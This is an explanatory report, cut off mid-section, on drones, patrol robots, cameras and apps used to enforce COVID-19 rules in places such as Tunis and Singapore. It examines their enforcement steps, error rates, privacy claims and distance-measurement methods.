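# Machines That Enforced Public Health Rules During the COVID-19 Pandemic

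## The rules, the machines and the steps of enforcement

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments, transport operators and businesses used machines to enforce public health rules. Police flew drones over parks, robots patrolled footpaths and stood at hospital doors, software searched camera images for uncovered faces, and phone apps checked whether people in quarantine were at home. Many of these machines only reminded people of a rule or showed officers where to look, but an app in Moscow led to fines. The general term for this is norm enforcement, which means making people follow a rule by detecting breaches and responding to them, with anything from a reminder to a fine.

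### The rules

Hale, Angrist and colleagues coded the policies of more than 180 countries in *A Global Panel Database of Pandemic Policies (Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker)*. They found that most governments moved to a high level of response within about two weeks in mid-March 2020, usually before their tenth death from the disease. *Variation in government responses to COVID-19* (Hale, Petherick and colleagues, 2022), a later paper from the same project, lists limits on gatherings, stay-at-home requirements, restrictions on internal movement and face coverings as separate kinds of policy, each with its own scale of strictness.

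Five kinds of rule recur in the cases that follow, and what a machine needs to check them varies considerably. A mask rule is the easiest to check, since one clear picture of a face may be enough. A distance rule requires an estimate of how far apart two people are standing, and often some way of telling whether they live together. For a limit on gatherings, the machine has to count people. A curfew, which orders people indoors between certain hours, requires a clock and a list of who is exempt. Quarantine applies to particular people, those who are infected or may have been exposed, so enforcing it requires knowing who a person is and where they should be.

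Enforcers of similar rules could also have different things to check. In spring 2020 Britain and France had broadly similar stay-at-home orders, but Hale and colleagues point out that only French residents had to submit a form before leaving home. The rules also changed over time. About a fifth of countries had reimposed stronger closure and containment measures by the end of December 2020, so the same walk in a park could be legal one month and illegal another.

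### Why officials turned to machines

One reason was a shortage of officers. Fox 5 New York's *One in five NYPD officers call out sick* (2020) reported that 6,974 uniformed members of the New York police, 19.3% of the force, were out sick on 6 April 2020. The New York City Independent Budget Office's *Sick Leave Usage* (2021) found that police officers used five times more sick leave that April than in April 2019. Payroll records do not give the cause of an officer's absence, and the police have unlimited sick leave, which might have inflated the figure. But traffic enforcement officers, who also deal with the public all day but do not have unlimited sick leave, had the same fivefold increase, while city accountants and engineers took about as much sick leave as before, or less.

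The other reason was the risk of infection. An officer who stops someone to ask about a mask has to stand close enough to talk. Ortiz-Prado, Andrade and colleagues (2022), in *High SARS-CoV-2 Infection Rates Among Special Forces Police Units*, tested 163 officers in Quito, Ecuador, in July 2020. Twenty (12.3%) were positive, and 17 of those had no symptoms, so they could have unknowingly infected the people they dealt with. The paper also reports that COVID-19 accounted for 145 of the 264 line-of-duty deaths among American police officers in 2020. The Quito officers were volunteers from two special units, and a positive test doesn't show where an officer caught the virus. These figures are decent evidence that policing was risky, but much weaker evidence about the risk of any one kind of check.

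Officials in Singapore put a four-legged robot into a park in May 2020. GovTech's *NParks and SNDGG trial SPOT robot for safe distancing operations* (2020) explains that remote control would reduce the manpower needed for patrols and the physical contact among staff, volunteers and visitors.

The two reasons call for different machines. A drone with a pilot and a loudspeaker is enough to protect an officer from infection, because it lets the officer keep a distance. To make up for missing officers, a machine has to do some of the work by itself, because a piloted drone still occupies its pilot. The early deployments mostly kept officers at a distance. *Applications of Robots for COVID-19 Response* (Murphy, Gandudi and Adams, 2020) collected reports of 203 uses of robots and drones between late March and early July 2020. The largest group in public safety was quarantine enforcement, with 33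 uses of drones and two of ground robots. The paper uses this term mostly for police patrols looking for large groups of people. It lists this work under remote operation, in which a person controls the machine from a distance, and not under automated uses. In some cases officers gave verbal warnings through the machine's speaker.

### The steps of enforcement

"Automated enforcement" is too coarse a term for these cases because enforcing a rule takes several separate acts. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) divided the process into surveillance, analysis and action, each of which an authority can automate to a different degree. In their example of full automation, the red-light camera, a sensor photographs the car, software looks up the owner from the number plate, and the system prints and posts a ticket. Even then, they note, an official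 may briefly check the case to limit errors.

Many pandemic machines did nothing beyond warning people, so a finer division of enforcement into six steps is more useful here. One example is a passenger without a mask on a railway platform where the operator requires one.

| Step | If a person does it | If a machine does it |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a possible breach | A guard notices a bare face | Software marks a face in the camera image as unmasked |
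| Judging whether it is a breach | The guard asks, and hears that the passenger has a medical exemption | Software applies a fixed test, such as a face uncovered for more than ten seconds |
| Warning | The guard asks the passenger to put on a mask | A loudspeaker plays a recorded request |
| Identifying the person | An officer asks for an identity card | Software matches the face to a stored photograph |
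| Penalising | The officer writes out a fine | The system issues a fine and sends it to the passenger's address |
| Hearing an appeal | An official listens to the passenger's account | Software compares the objection with a list of accepted grounds |

An operator can mix the two columns in almost any way and stop at any row. A camera may detect an unmasked face and a guard may do everything after that. With a remotely operated drone, a person may carry out every step from a distance. Human review is a narrower arrangement, in which a person checks the machine's finding before anyone acts on it against the individual.

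Judging is more complicated than a table makes it look. A guard who hears about the exemption can accept it, doubt it, or decide that confronting a passenger who is eating isn't worth the trouble. Lawyers call this freedom discretion. The ten-second test doesn't allow for it unless somebody wrote the exception in beforehand.

Automating one step of enforcement can also create pressure to automate the others. Hartzog and colleagues consider an agency that automates only surveillance. Its cameras produce far more suspected breaches than officers can review, which gives the agency a reason to automate the judging as well, and then the penalties. A guard on a platform may notice a few dozen people without masks in a shift, while cameras running all day on every platform in a city could produce thousands of alerts for someone to assess.

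### Counting, warning, reporting and penalising

Machines that look alike can have very different consequences for a passenger without a mask. Some only count, recording for instance the share of passengers wearing masks at a station on a given morning, and nobody approaches the passenger. Others warn the people in front of them. Others send an alert to an officer, who decides what to do next. Others impose a penalty, such as a fine, with or without human review.

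Engineers make a similar distinction. Saaybi, Majid and colleagues (2022), in *Covy*, describe a prototype robot for encouraging people to keep their distance. They call a system passive if it only detects and analyses behaviour and active if it gives feedback to the people concerned. They regard the lack of feedback as the obvious limitation of passive systems. It is a limitation for an engineer trying to slow a virus, but it also makes a counting camera comparatively mild for passengers.

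*Making Sense of the Robotized Pandemic Response* (2020), a comparison of deployments in Canada and worldwide, describes robots that served as "mobile speakers" for distancing guidelines and others that directed law enforcement personnel to places where people were breaking the rules. A mobile speaker can work without detecting anything, playing the same message to an empty path, a couple who share a home or a crowd. A warning in the stricter sense follows a detected breach and tells particular people that they broke a rule, so it can accuse them by mistake.

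Many machines had more than one function. The Singapore park robot played a recorded message and carried cameras to estimate how many people were in the park. GovTech stated that these cameras could not recognise individuals. In September 2021, Singapore tried out a wheeled robot called Xavier. *Meet our newest patrol pal Xavier* (2021), by HTX, the government technology agency behind the robot, explains that when Xavier detected conduct such as smoking in a prohibited area, it alerted a control centre and displayed a warning on the spot.

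### Measuring errors

A machine that flags people for breaking a rule can make a mistake by flagging someone who obeyed it (a false positive) or missing someone who broke it (a false negative). FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives. TP (true positives) is the number of rule-breakers the machine flagged, and TN (true negatives) is the number of rule-abiding people it did not flag. Three measures are calculated from these counts.

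- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real breaches that the machine flags.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of rule-abiding people whom the machine leaves unflagged.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged people who really broke the rule.

Low sensitivity means that many breaches go unnoticed. Specificity matters most to people who follow the rule, because more of them are wrongly flagged when it is low. An officer who receives an alert wants to know the precision, which is the chance that the person on the screen broke the rule. Precision depends on the crowd as well as the software, and it falls when nearly everyone complies.

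"Positive" here means "flagged as a breach". If a developer instead counts "mask present" as the positive result, positive and negative swap, and sensitivity is the share of masked faces that the software recognises as masked.

These definitions also refer to the rule, not the picture. If the passenger on the platform has a medical exemption, software that correctly marks the face as unmasked still produces a false positive, because the rule did not require a mask. A test on a collection of photographs measures only how well the software reads faces. It does not count the additional errors caused by exemptions, which no improvement in the camera will remove.

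### Mask detection and facial recognition

Public debate about pandemic cameras often confused mask detection with facial recognition. Mask detection classifies a face as masked or unmasked without identifying the person. Facial recognition matches a face to a known identity, so it needs a stored set of faces linked to names or records, which mask detection does not need. In the platform example, mask detection belongs to the first step and facial recognition to the fourth.

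An authority can use either mask detection or facial recognition without the other. A station may count bare faces without identifying anyone, and police may identify a passenger without facial recognition by asking for an identity card. But both kinds of software can work from the same image, so if the operator keeps the pictures after checking them for masks, someone can run facial recognition on them later, for the original purpose or a different one. Deleting each picture once the software has classified it prevents this. Using a system or its data for purposes other than the one that justified its introduction is known as function creep.

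### What surveys of pandemic robots can tell

The most detailed count of robots in this role comes from Aymerich-Franch and Ferrer (2022), in *Liaison, safeguard, and well-being*. They studied social robots, which are designed to interact with people in human surroundings. Between March and November 2020 they searched for "COVID-19", "robots" and "social robots" and reviewed more than 1,000 sources: news outlets, technology blogs, manufacturers' websites and social media accounts, research papers and personal messages. They counted a case only if an organisation had actually used the robot and had deployed or adapted it because of the pandemic. The robot also had to have a body, be able to move and communicate, and be at least partly autonomous, though they made exceptions for some remotely operated machines. They found 240 cases, involving 86 robot models in 41 countries.

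In 67 of these cases, involving 25 models, the robots enforced protective measures. They checked whether people wore masks, kept their distance or had a fever, and could ask them to put on a mask or move farther apart, or bar them from the building. Most stood at the entrances of hospitals, nursing homes, shopping malls, grocery stores, hotels, restaurants, schools and offices. Others moved around airports, outdoor public spaces or highway checkpoints. A red-light camera has no equivalent to refusing entry, which penalizes visitors immediately and doesn't require the robot to identify them.

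The figure of 67 includes temperature checks, although having a fever does not breach any rule. Aymerich-Franch and Ferrer put surveillance and patrolling in a separate group of 45 cases and general or personal safety advice in another of 77. Most robots had several functions, so one robot can appear in all three groups, and the counts cannot be added together to get a total. The entry criteria excluded fixed cameras because they do not move and phone apps because they have no body.

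The figure of 67 out of 240 also can't be used to estimate the share of all pandemic robots that enforced rules, because nobody knows how many robots there were and the two researchers did not draw their cases at random. They warn that the sample is not representative and that language and media coverage affected what they could find. Media coverage favours unusual robots, and Murphy and colleagues remark that a novel animal-like robot in a few trial locations may attract more attention than disinfecting robots in hundreds of hospitals. Manufacturers also had reasons to seek publicity, and some gained it by lending robots free of charge.

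The surveys give different pictures of the typical enforcing machine, largely because each team was looking for different things. In the 2020 collection by Murphy, Gandudi and Adams, it is a police drone with a pilot. In the collection by Aymerich-Franch and Ferrer, which draws on the same year, it is an at least partly autonomous robot at a door.

In a larger survey, *An Analysis of International Use of Robots for COVID-19*, Murphy, Amin and colleagues (2021) extended the count to a full year and found 338 uses in 48 countries, 98 of them in public safety. They call their data "most certainly incomplete and noisy". The underlying reports often did not state how long a robot had worked or how well, and some entries probably record a demonstration rather than regular service. A robot shown to reporters for one afternoon can therefore count as much as one that stood at a hospital door for months.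 The surveys have no figures on effectiveness, such as how often a robot was right that someone wasn't wearing a mask, or how many people put on a mask after it spoke to them.

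## Patrol robots in Tunis and Singapore

In March 2020 police in Tunis began patrolling the city's streets with a wheeled robot. Singapore tried out a four-legged robot in a park that May and a pair of wheeled ones in a busy town centre in September 2021. All of them had cameras and gave instructions to passers-by, but they differed considerably in which tasks people did and which the software did.

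| Step | PGuard, Tunis, 2020 | Spot, Singapore, 2020 | Xavier, Singapore, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | An officer watching the robot's video | Software counted visitors; accounts differ on whether it also checked distances | Software |
| Judging | The officer | Nobody, before the message played | Software, then officers in a control centre |
| Speaking | The officer, or a recording | A recording | A message on a screen, or officers by intercom or recording |
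| Identifying | The officer, from papers held up to the camera | Nobody | Nobody during the trial |

Aymerich-Franch and Ferrer found that some patrol robots connected the public to security staff who spoke through the machine, while others ran programs that responded when software detected a risk. PGuard connected people to staff, Xavier did some of both, and Spot mostly just played its message.

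### PGuard in Tunis

Tunisia imposed a night curfew on 17 March 2020 and a nationwide lockdown on 22 March. People could still go out for medical reasons or to buy necessities. Tunisie Numérique (2020) reported that PGuard made its first tour two days into the lockdown, in front of the interior ministry.

Enova Robotics, a company in the coastal city of Sousse, designed the PGuard for security patrols. The National's *Tunisia 'robocop' enforces coronavirus lockdown* dates the first one to 2015 and reports that Enova sold the robots mostly to companies abroad. The PGuard has four wheels, infrared cameras, a thermal camera, a laser rangefinder and an alarm with sound and light. Enova's commercial director said in *Coronavirus* (Speakman Cordall, 2020) that an operator could control it over wifi or 4G from almost any distance.

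The police who operated the robots in Tunis worked from an operations room at the interior ministry, according to *P-Guard Robot*, a page from WeGO, an international association of cities. When an officer saw someone on the robot's video, they brought the robot over and asked through it why the person was out. GhanaWeb's *Coronavirus Tunisia deploys police robot on lockdown patrol*, a reprinted BBC report, explains that people then had to hold their identity card and other papers up to the camera for the officers to check. On a soundtrack the ministry published, a voice asks a suspected violator, "What are you doing? Show me your ID."

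The best-known stop was gentler. Arab News' *Robots enforce Tunis street COVID-19 lockdown, stopping curfew breakers* (2020) describes the video, in which a man steps out of his apartment block into an empty street and the robot confronts him. A voice shouts to ask whether he knows about the lockdown and where he is going. He says he is going to buy cigarettes, and the voice lets him carry on, provided he is quick and goes straight home afterwards. In GhanaWeb's version, the reply is "OK buy your tobacco, but be quick and go home."

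Arab News and GhanaWeb both attribute these words to the robot, while Speakman Cordall attributes them to the operator. The operator is much more likely to have said them, given the control room, and Privacy International's *Tunisia* also lists the machines as remotely controlled by humans. The attribution matters because software that could listen to an excuse, weigh it and choose a mild response would have been remarkable in 2020, whereas an officer does this many times a day. The lockdown allowed shopping for necessities, and the officer decided not to argue about whether cigarettes were one. None of the three accounts mentions the man showing his papers, so the officer may have skipped that step too.

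PGuard played recorded appeals to respect the law and stay at home, and its creator, Anis Sahbani, said it could also operate autonomously. But in every reported stop, an officer had to ask the questions and read the papers. The robot protected officers from infection but, like a piloted drone, probably did little to relieve a shortage of them.

Enova refused to tell the BBC what a PGuard cost or how many the ministry was using, calling the number confidential. The National gives a price of 100,000 to 130,000 euros and reports that an unnamed donor gave the ministry some of the robots. The ministry did not have to decide whether the donated robots were worth the price, so their use on the streets is weak evidence that the police found them cost-effective.

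The robots were a small part of a much harsher police operation. An interior ministry spokesman cited by Speakman Cordall said police had taken 1,031 people into custody since the curfew began in mid-March and had detained another 197 for flouting the lockdown. WeGO lists a fine of 50 dinars or more, about 17 US dollars, for breaking either the curfew or the lockdown. The spokesman's figures do not show how many cases, if any, began with a robot. An operator in a control room can question a person and read an identity card through the robot, but police still have to send someone to make an arrest.

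Press reports suggest that the public was mostly amused. The National called PGuard a hit on social media, where people posted footage of it from several parts of the capital, and Speakman Cordall thought the robots gave residents a badly needed distraction. GhanaWeb reported that some people welcomed the robots, while others complained that they "moved too slowly" to be effective. WeGO says PGuard helped ensure that residents followed the rules, but it gives no figures and cites only news reports.

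### Spot in Bishan-Ang Mo Kio Park

Singapore kept its parks open during the partial lockdown that began in April 2020. Thousands of "safe distancing ambassadors" asked people in parks, malls and markets to keep apart, and 30 drones helped officers see how crowded the parks were. On 8 May the parks board and the government's technology agencies added Spot, a four-legged robot made by the American company Boston Dynamics. Under GovTech's terms, the trial would last two weeks and cover a 3 km stretch of Bishan-Ang Mo Kio Park during off-peak hours only, with at least one parks officer beside the robot. Legs suited the park's uneven ground better than wheels. In *Confused dogs & safe-distancing humans*, Thet (2020) put the robot's speed at around 1.6 metres per second and noted that its walk was loud enough for joggers to hear it coming.

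The message was a recording of a woman's voice saying "please stand at least one meter apart," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Singapore enforces social distancing* (2020). The newspaper describes Spot playing it as a cyclist rode past. Nothing suggests that the cyclist was too close to anyone, but the message was a general reminder, so nobody needed to check before playing it. The newspaper also reports that Spot moved mostly by remote control. The robot's own software could detect people and objects within a metre to avoid collisions.

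Accounts differ on whether Spot could detect if people were keeping their distance. In May, *Robot reminds visitors of safe distancing measures in Singapore park* reported that GovTech was still looking to develop software for this. On 22 June, GovTech's *Navigating a post circuit breaker Singapore with data driven tech* (2020) stated that Spot already did this using deep-learning algorithms, which are trained on examples. The engineers may have added the software during the trial, or the GovTech article may have described software that was not yet finished. Neither account connects the software to the recorded message.

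David De Cremer, a scholar at the National University of Singapore, described another idea to the Los Angeles Times: logging how far apart people were and for how long, so that software could tell companions from strangers passing on a path. That could keep the software from flagging couples who live together. But to time an encounter, the software has to follow the same two people from one image to the next, which would have made the cameras more intrusive. GovTech had assured the public that Spot's cameras would not be able to track or recognise specific individuals.

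Officials gave infection and manpower as the reasons for the trial. Michael Perry, a vice-president of Boston Dynamics, gave another in Communications of the ACM's *Creepy Robots of the Coronavirus Era*. He said the authorities had been impressed with Spot at an outdoor quarantine centre, and looked for a robot to give distancing advice after someone who refused to follow the rules stabbed a distancing ambassador. In the Los Angeles Times's account of what is probably the same attack, the victim was a parks officer and the attacker was a man who had been illegally cutting plants while not wearing a mask. Protecting staff from violence is a reasonable use for a machine that gives warnings, but the trial could offer little protection because an officer walked next to the robot.

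NextShark's *Robot Dogs Now Patrol Singapore to Tell People to Social Distance* notes that people who broke the distancing rules faced fines of up to 10,000 Singapore dollars and up to six months in prison, but that Spot did not enforce these penalties. Spot followed a similar robot in Singapore, O-R3, a four-wheeled surveillance robot that the national water agency had converted in April to broadcast distancing messages at Bedok Reservoir Park. O-R3 patrolled there in the mornings and evenings, the busiest times of day.

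If the trial succeeded, the parks board would consider using Spot at peak hours and study plans for other parks. GovTech reported in June that the trial had ended and that its engineers were working to make Spot fully autonomous. By October 2021, the former safe distancing robot had been assigned to make laser scans of structures on building sites, according to Singapore Land Authority's *Robot Dog to Conduct Scans at Worksites* (2021).

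### Xavier in Toa Payoh Central

Xavier, the wheeled robot from the government agency HTX, had to do more by itself than PGuard or Spot. Murphy and colleagues observed that most public spaces where robots worked in spring 2020 were empty or nearly so. Xavier, however, was tested in Toa Payoh Central, a crowded shopping and housing district, and HTX (2021) described the trial as the first in which ground robots would patrol a public area with high foot traffic. For three weeks from 5 September 2021, two Xaviers drove themselves along routes that officers had set in advance, steering around pedestrians and vehicles.

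Their cameras sent video to software that looked for five things:

- smoking in prohibited areas
- illegal hawking, or street selling
- improperly parked bicycles
- gatherings of more than five people
- motorcycles and motorised mobility devices on footpaths

When the robot detected an apparent violation, it alerted the control centre and displayed a message on its screen at the same time. Officers in the centre could then watch the video, talk to the people through an intercom, play a recorded message or send someone. No one reviewed the displayed message before it appeared, but anything more serious required an officer to act. If the software made a mistake, people in a busy square could see a warning for something they had not done, but the harm during the trial went no further than that.

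It isn't always clear from reports whether an officer or the robot decided to warn people. CBS News' *Singapore trials patrol robots to warn people of "undesirable" behavior* describes a Xavier stopping in front of elderly residents watching a chess match. A robotic voice told them to keep one metre apart and to "keep to five persons per group". An officer may have played the message after an alert, since HTX lists recorded audio among the tools that officers used from the control centre, or the whole sequence may have been automatic.

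The chess match also shows why a limit on gatherings is hard to check. The software can count people, but the rule applies to groups, and eight people around a chessboard may be one group, or two groups and a stranger who stopped to look. Illegal hawking is hard to identify because a camera can show that someone is selling something but not whether they have a licence. A bicycle in the wrong place is much easier to identify because only its location matters.

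HTX built separate algorithms for the participating agencies, whose requirements differed. In its feature on the project, HTX acknowledged a shortage of real-world data, especially for rare situations. To address this, the engineers collected video at the trial site from the height of the robot's cameras and in some cases added computer-generated scenes and public datasets. HTX also wrote that the software had to be very precise, but the feature gives no error rates. These would be particularly useful for rare offences, where the share of correct alerts tends to be lowest.

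### Claims about manpower and privacy

Several agencies behind the Singapore trials, including GovTech and HTX, claimed that the robots would save labour. HTX also collected statements about Xavier from officials of the partner agencies. Lily Ling of the Singapore Food Agency pointed out that watching for illegal hawkers takes many officers across the island, and expected robots to reduce the need for physical patrols. Calvin Ng of the Land Transport Authority hoped that Xavier would deter people from riding on footpaths and identify new trouble spots where the authority could concentrate its officers.

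The Spot trial, as GovTech described it, cannot have saved much labour. One person controlled the robot remotely and at least one officer walked with it, so a patrol that a single officer could have made took at least two people. That is normal for a first trial, and it is weak evidence of how many people a mature system would need. Xavier was more likely to save labour because it drove and detected violations by itself, and the control centre could supervise several robots at once. But somebody still had to watch the dashboard and respond to alerts, and the number of officers the robots replaced would depend heavily on how many alerts were false.

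No published results on accuracy, compliance or labour saved seem to exist for any of the three deployments. GovTech's June 2020 article reports the end of the Spot trial but does not give the number of people who changed their behaviour or compare the visitor estimates with a manual count. *Enhancing public health and safety with autonomous robots*, by NCS, the contractor that helped to build Xavier's dashboard, claims greater operational efficiency without giving numbers. The nearest substitute for compliance data is a research experiment, *Autonomous Social Distancing in Urban Environments using a Quadruped Robot*, in which about half of the people whom a robot approached followed its suggestion.

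The agencies could have measured how well the robots worked without much difficulty. They could have recorded the distances between visitors before and after Spot passed, or had officers check a sample of Xavier's alerts against the video. They may have done so without publishing the results. Without those results, the claims about efficiency only describe what officials hoped for.

The privacy assurances were specific but narrow. GovTech promised that Spot would collect no personal data. According to CBS News, the government defended Xavier by saying it was not using the robots to identify offenders or take action against them during the trial. A spokesperson quoted by NDTV also ruled out law enforcement "during the trial". Neither statement about Xavier covered later use, and the agencies themselves talked about enforcement. On the same day, HTX published two versions of a remark by its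 robotics director, Cheng Wee Kiang, who says Xavier brings "greater operational efficiency" in the press release and "greater enforcement efficiency" in the feature.

Singaporeans had a recent reason to wonder how long such assurances would last. Earlier in 2021, the authorities had admitted that police had accessed data from the official contact-tracing system. After what CBS News described as a rare public backlash, the government passed legislation to limit the use of the data. In the same report, Indulekshmi Rajeswari, a privacy lawyer from Singapore, said that privacy law placed no constraints on the government.

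### Public reaction in Singapore and abroad

Spot provoked far stronger reactions than PGuard, many of them from people who had only seen it on video. Critics outside Singapore called it "creepy" and "frightening," according to the Los Angeles Times, and one tweeted about robots with tasers. Communications of the ACM reports that commenters on news sites threatened to take a hammer, a baseball bat or a shotgun to such a robot, and that the American comedian Stephen Colbert compared it to the killer robot dog in an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. Boston Dynamics' lease terms forbade using its robots to harm or intimidate people, though the viewers who made these comparisons presumably did not know that.

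Two specialists in human-robot interaction criticised the trial on more technical grounds. Tony Belpaeme of Ghent University told Communications of the ACM that Spot was "not at all designed to look endearing" and that its tense, fast movements made it seem nervous. Kerstin Dautenhahn of the University of Waterloo argued that agencies in a hurry had used robots without the social skills for the job, and that this could damage the reputation of robots in general. Robots should approach people slowly and from the front, according to a standard principle in the field, but in the online video Spot seemed to move in several directions while people scattered.

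Perry was not surprised by the controversy and thought that people would fear the robot less once they understood what it was good for. He also passed on a partner's suggestion that Spot should shift its weight slightly when standing, as if breathing, because an animal that stands perfectly still may be about to pounce. A less frightening robot would be better for people in the park, but it's unclear how this would affect obedience. Belpaeme said that researchers know how a robot can persuade people but not how it can coerce them.

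*Safe Spot* (2024), a paper on how people perceive four-legged robots, reports that evidence on what it feels like to be near one was still mostly lacking. It cites one study of social-distancing robots in which people generally responded positively. This is some reason to think that online comments exaggerate the fear, although people who are at ease with a robot in an experiment may not accept it as a police tool.

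Critics of Xavier objected less to the robot's appearance than to its purpose. A research assistant quoted by CBS News said the robot reminded her of RoboCop and a "dystopian world of robots". Lee Yi Ting, a digital rights activist, said such devices added to a feeling that people in Singapore must watch what they say and do. In *Robots monitor for 'undesirable behaviour' in Singapore*, Wray (2021) cites a warning by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, that police robots in general could lead to profiling and the harassment of innocent people. Wray also notes that New York's police had ended a trial of a robot dog earlier that year after widespread criticism.

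Criticism did not end Singapore's use of patrol robots, but this does not mean that the public approved of them. The Los Angeles Times called the country an amenable testing ground because its ruling party enjoyed high trust, encouraged technology and muzzled dissent. Singapore already had about 90,000 police cameras in 2021, and the home affairs minister wanted more than 200,000 by 2030, so two robots added little to what the police could see.

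In *Friends or foes, are these robots and AI in our midst?*, the Singaporean technology journalist Siew (2021) is more divided. Siew had just seen a man fishing beside a "no fishing" sign in a park. A voice from a loudspeaker told the man that fishing was not allowed, and he left. Siew took the warning to be automatic, liked that no officer had to come, and wished that Xavier would do the same to groups of people with their masks pulled down. But Siew also worried that robots lack the nuance of ambassadors, who often have to talk people into complying, and insisted that people must be able to see which authority is behind the machine. The fishing story suggests that a fixed camera and a loudspeaker can deliver the same warning without a robot.

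### Health rules and public order on one machine

Only one of Xavier's five targets, gatherings of more than five people, came from the rules for the pandemic. The others were ordinary offences that would outlast it. Combining them was practical because one robot could patrol for several agencies that would otherwise each send officers. Health and public order also overlap, as Singapore's National Environment Agency classes smoking in prohibited areas and littering as public health offences.

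The two reasons officials gave for pandemic robots do not apply equally to all five rules. A robot that asks a crowd to disperse may save an officer from infection, but a badly parked bicycle poses no infection risk. The shortage of workers applies to every rule and does not end with an epidemic, and officials emphasised this reason for Xavier. Kristen Thomasen, an expert in robotics law, told the Los Angeles Times during the Spot trial that emergencies shift the balance towards technologies that address the emergency, so clear government limits on their use are crucial. By that reasoning, the pandemic could justify detecting gatherings, but each of the other uses would need its own justification.

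Xavier's software treated each kind of conduct separately, which made it easy to add rules. It also meant that HTX could drop the gathering limit when the law changed and leave the robot looking for smokers and hawkers. Residents who got used to the robot during the emergency might then have accepted it afterwards for purposes they would not have accepted at the start. This would not have been function creep in the strict sense, because HTX announced all five targets on the first day.

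Before the pandemic, PGuard was a security robot for industrial sites, airports and borders. Enforcing a lockdown was an unusual job for it, but that was how a police robot came to the streets of Tunis, where Tunisia's interior ministry deployed it. In May 2022, *Tunisia* (Koba, 2022) described the ministry as using PGuard to maintain public order.

### Patrol robots since the pandemic

*Dashboard to control all Home Team robots on trial at Toa Payoh* (The Star, January 2022) reported Singapore's next step, a test in which one person would control several police robots at once, including a robotic dog called Rover-X. If the system works, it would remove the main obstacle to saving labour with remotely operated robots.

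Robots began regular police work in Singapore at Changi Airport. *Police Patrol Robots in Action* (Babajahn, 2023) describes two that had patrolled Terminal 4 since April 2023. Each has a camera on a mast that extends to 2.3 metres, speakers, a screen, and a button travellers can press to call the police. During an incident, the robot can use its siren and lights to keep people back until officers arrive. These robots are a permanent deployment, whereas Xavier was a trial, but their listed capabilities do not include software for spotting offences, which Xavier had. Dawn reported in June 2023 that the police planned to deploy more robots across Singapore, after more than five years of small trials.

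In July 2025 the police began testing GIBSON in the same terminal. The robot can patrol autonomously or carry an officer, according to the Singapore Police Force's *GIBSON The Robotic Platform Transforming Policing at Changi Airport* (2025). According to the force's *From Frontlines to Frontiers* (2026), patrol robots will go to the airport's terminals and selected public transport hubs.

Prisons are a more coercive setting because inmates can't walk away from a robot, as visitors to Bishan-Ang Mo Kio Park could from Spot. *Robot trials in prison* (Khattar, 2026), published in September, describes tests of robots that help supervise inmates and respond to incidents. One is a 500-kilogram machine that can be the first to reach a rowdy prison yard. Later that month, Singapore opened a centre for humanoid robots, with a commitment of about 100 million Singapore dollars. *AI humanoid robots to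 be deployed with Home Team officers by 2028* (Sun, 2026) lists possible uses such as responding to chemical leaks, investigating after explosions and searching cells. The minister Edwin Tong said the robots would take on routine, physically demanding or dangerous work, leaving officers the work that needs empathy and judgement.

Military Africa quotes the American ambassador in Tunis, Joey Hood, as saying that the United States will import fifty security robots from Enova, the Tunisian manufacturer.

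Kuwait plans to go further than Tunis or Singapore did during the pandemic. The International Trade Administration's *Kuwait AI-Powered Robotics Initiative for Public Safety*, a notice for American exporters, describes an interior ministry plan from March 2026 to put robots in shopping malls and public car parks. The robots would send live video to the ministry's facial recognition systems, which would pick out wanted people and vehicles and automatically alert a control room. PGuard's operators identified people only after stopping them, and GovTech said Spot's cameras could not identify anyone. The Kuwaiti robots would check the faces of shoppers not suspected of anything, and a false match could send officers after the wrong person. The ministry wants four-legged robots with wheels and expects to introduce them between the last quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027. The US$12 million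 budget also has to cover firefighting robots.

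## Automated warnings to keep a distance

Spot's recorded message in Singapore was a general reminder, but a machine that warns two particular people they are too close together has to measure the distance between them. In 2020, Amazon installed screens that did this in its warehouses, and research teams built robots that approached people and asked them to move apart.

### How a camera measures the gap

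The number of pixels between two people in an image is a poor guide to the distance between them. A gap that fills half the picture near the camera may cover only a few dozen pixels at the far end of a hall. In the University of Maryland study *COVID surveillance robot*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2021) used a method that corrects for this when a fixed camera points down at a flat floor.

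1. Software detects the people in the image and draws a box around each one.
2. It takes the middle of the box's bottom edge as the point where the person's feet meet the ground.
3. It converts that point into a position on a ground plan, as if the camera were looking straight down.
4. It calculates the distance between every pair of people on the plan.
5. It reports a breach if a pair stays closer than the limit for longer than a set time.

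The conversion in step 3 is called a homography. An engineer marks four points on the floor that form a rectangle, and the software calculates a table of nine numbers, the matrix M, that maps these points to their places on the plan. For any other floor point at (x, y) in the image, multiplying M by (x, y, 1) gives three numbers (u, v, w), and the position on the plan is (u/w, v/w), where dividing by w corrects for perspective. The engineer also measures how many pixels on the plan equal one metre.

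The distance between two people can then be calculated with the Pythagorean theorem. If their feet are 1.2 m apart along one axis of the plan and 1.5 m apart along the other, the distance is √(1.2² + 1.5²), or about 1.92 m, which breaks a 2 m rule. Ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred people form 4,950, so the number of distances to check grows much faster than the crowd.

The method uses the feet because the conversion works only for points on the floor. Suppose the camera is 4 m up, as it was in Maryland, and a person stands 5 m from the spot below it. If a suitcase hides the lowest 50 cm of the person's legs and the box stops there, the software places the person about 70 cm too far away. Software that fills in the hidden part of the body can avoid this error, and the Maryland team found that their fixed camera worked well when people partly hid each other.

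A robot's camera is usually too low for this method. The Maryland robot used a depth camera, which measures how far away each point in the image is, and combined that distance with the person's direction. Ordinary security cameras do not record depth. PeekingDuck's *Social Distancing*, the manual for a computer vision toolkit, describes a simpler approximation that locates points on the body, such as joints, and uses rules of thumb to estimate how far away the person is. A rule that relies on how large a body looks will tend to place children too far away.

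The time limit in step 5 keeps the software from flagging people who merely walk past each other. *COVID-Robot* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the Maryland study, set the limit at five seconds.

### Errors near the limit

Small measurement errors matter most for people who are standing close to the limit. Suppose that a rule requires 2.0 m and that the camera's errors follow a bell curve around the true distance, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. About two thirds of its measurements are then within 0.2 m of the truth. A pair standing 2.1 m apart obeys the rule, but the software flags them whenever it measures less than 2.0 m. That takes an error of half a standard deviation in the wrong direction:

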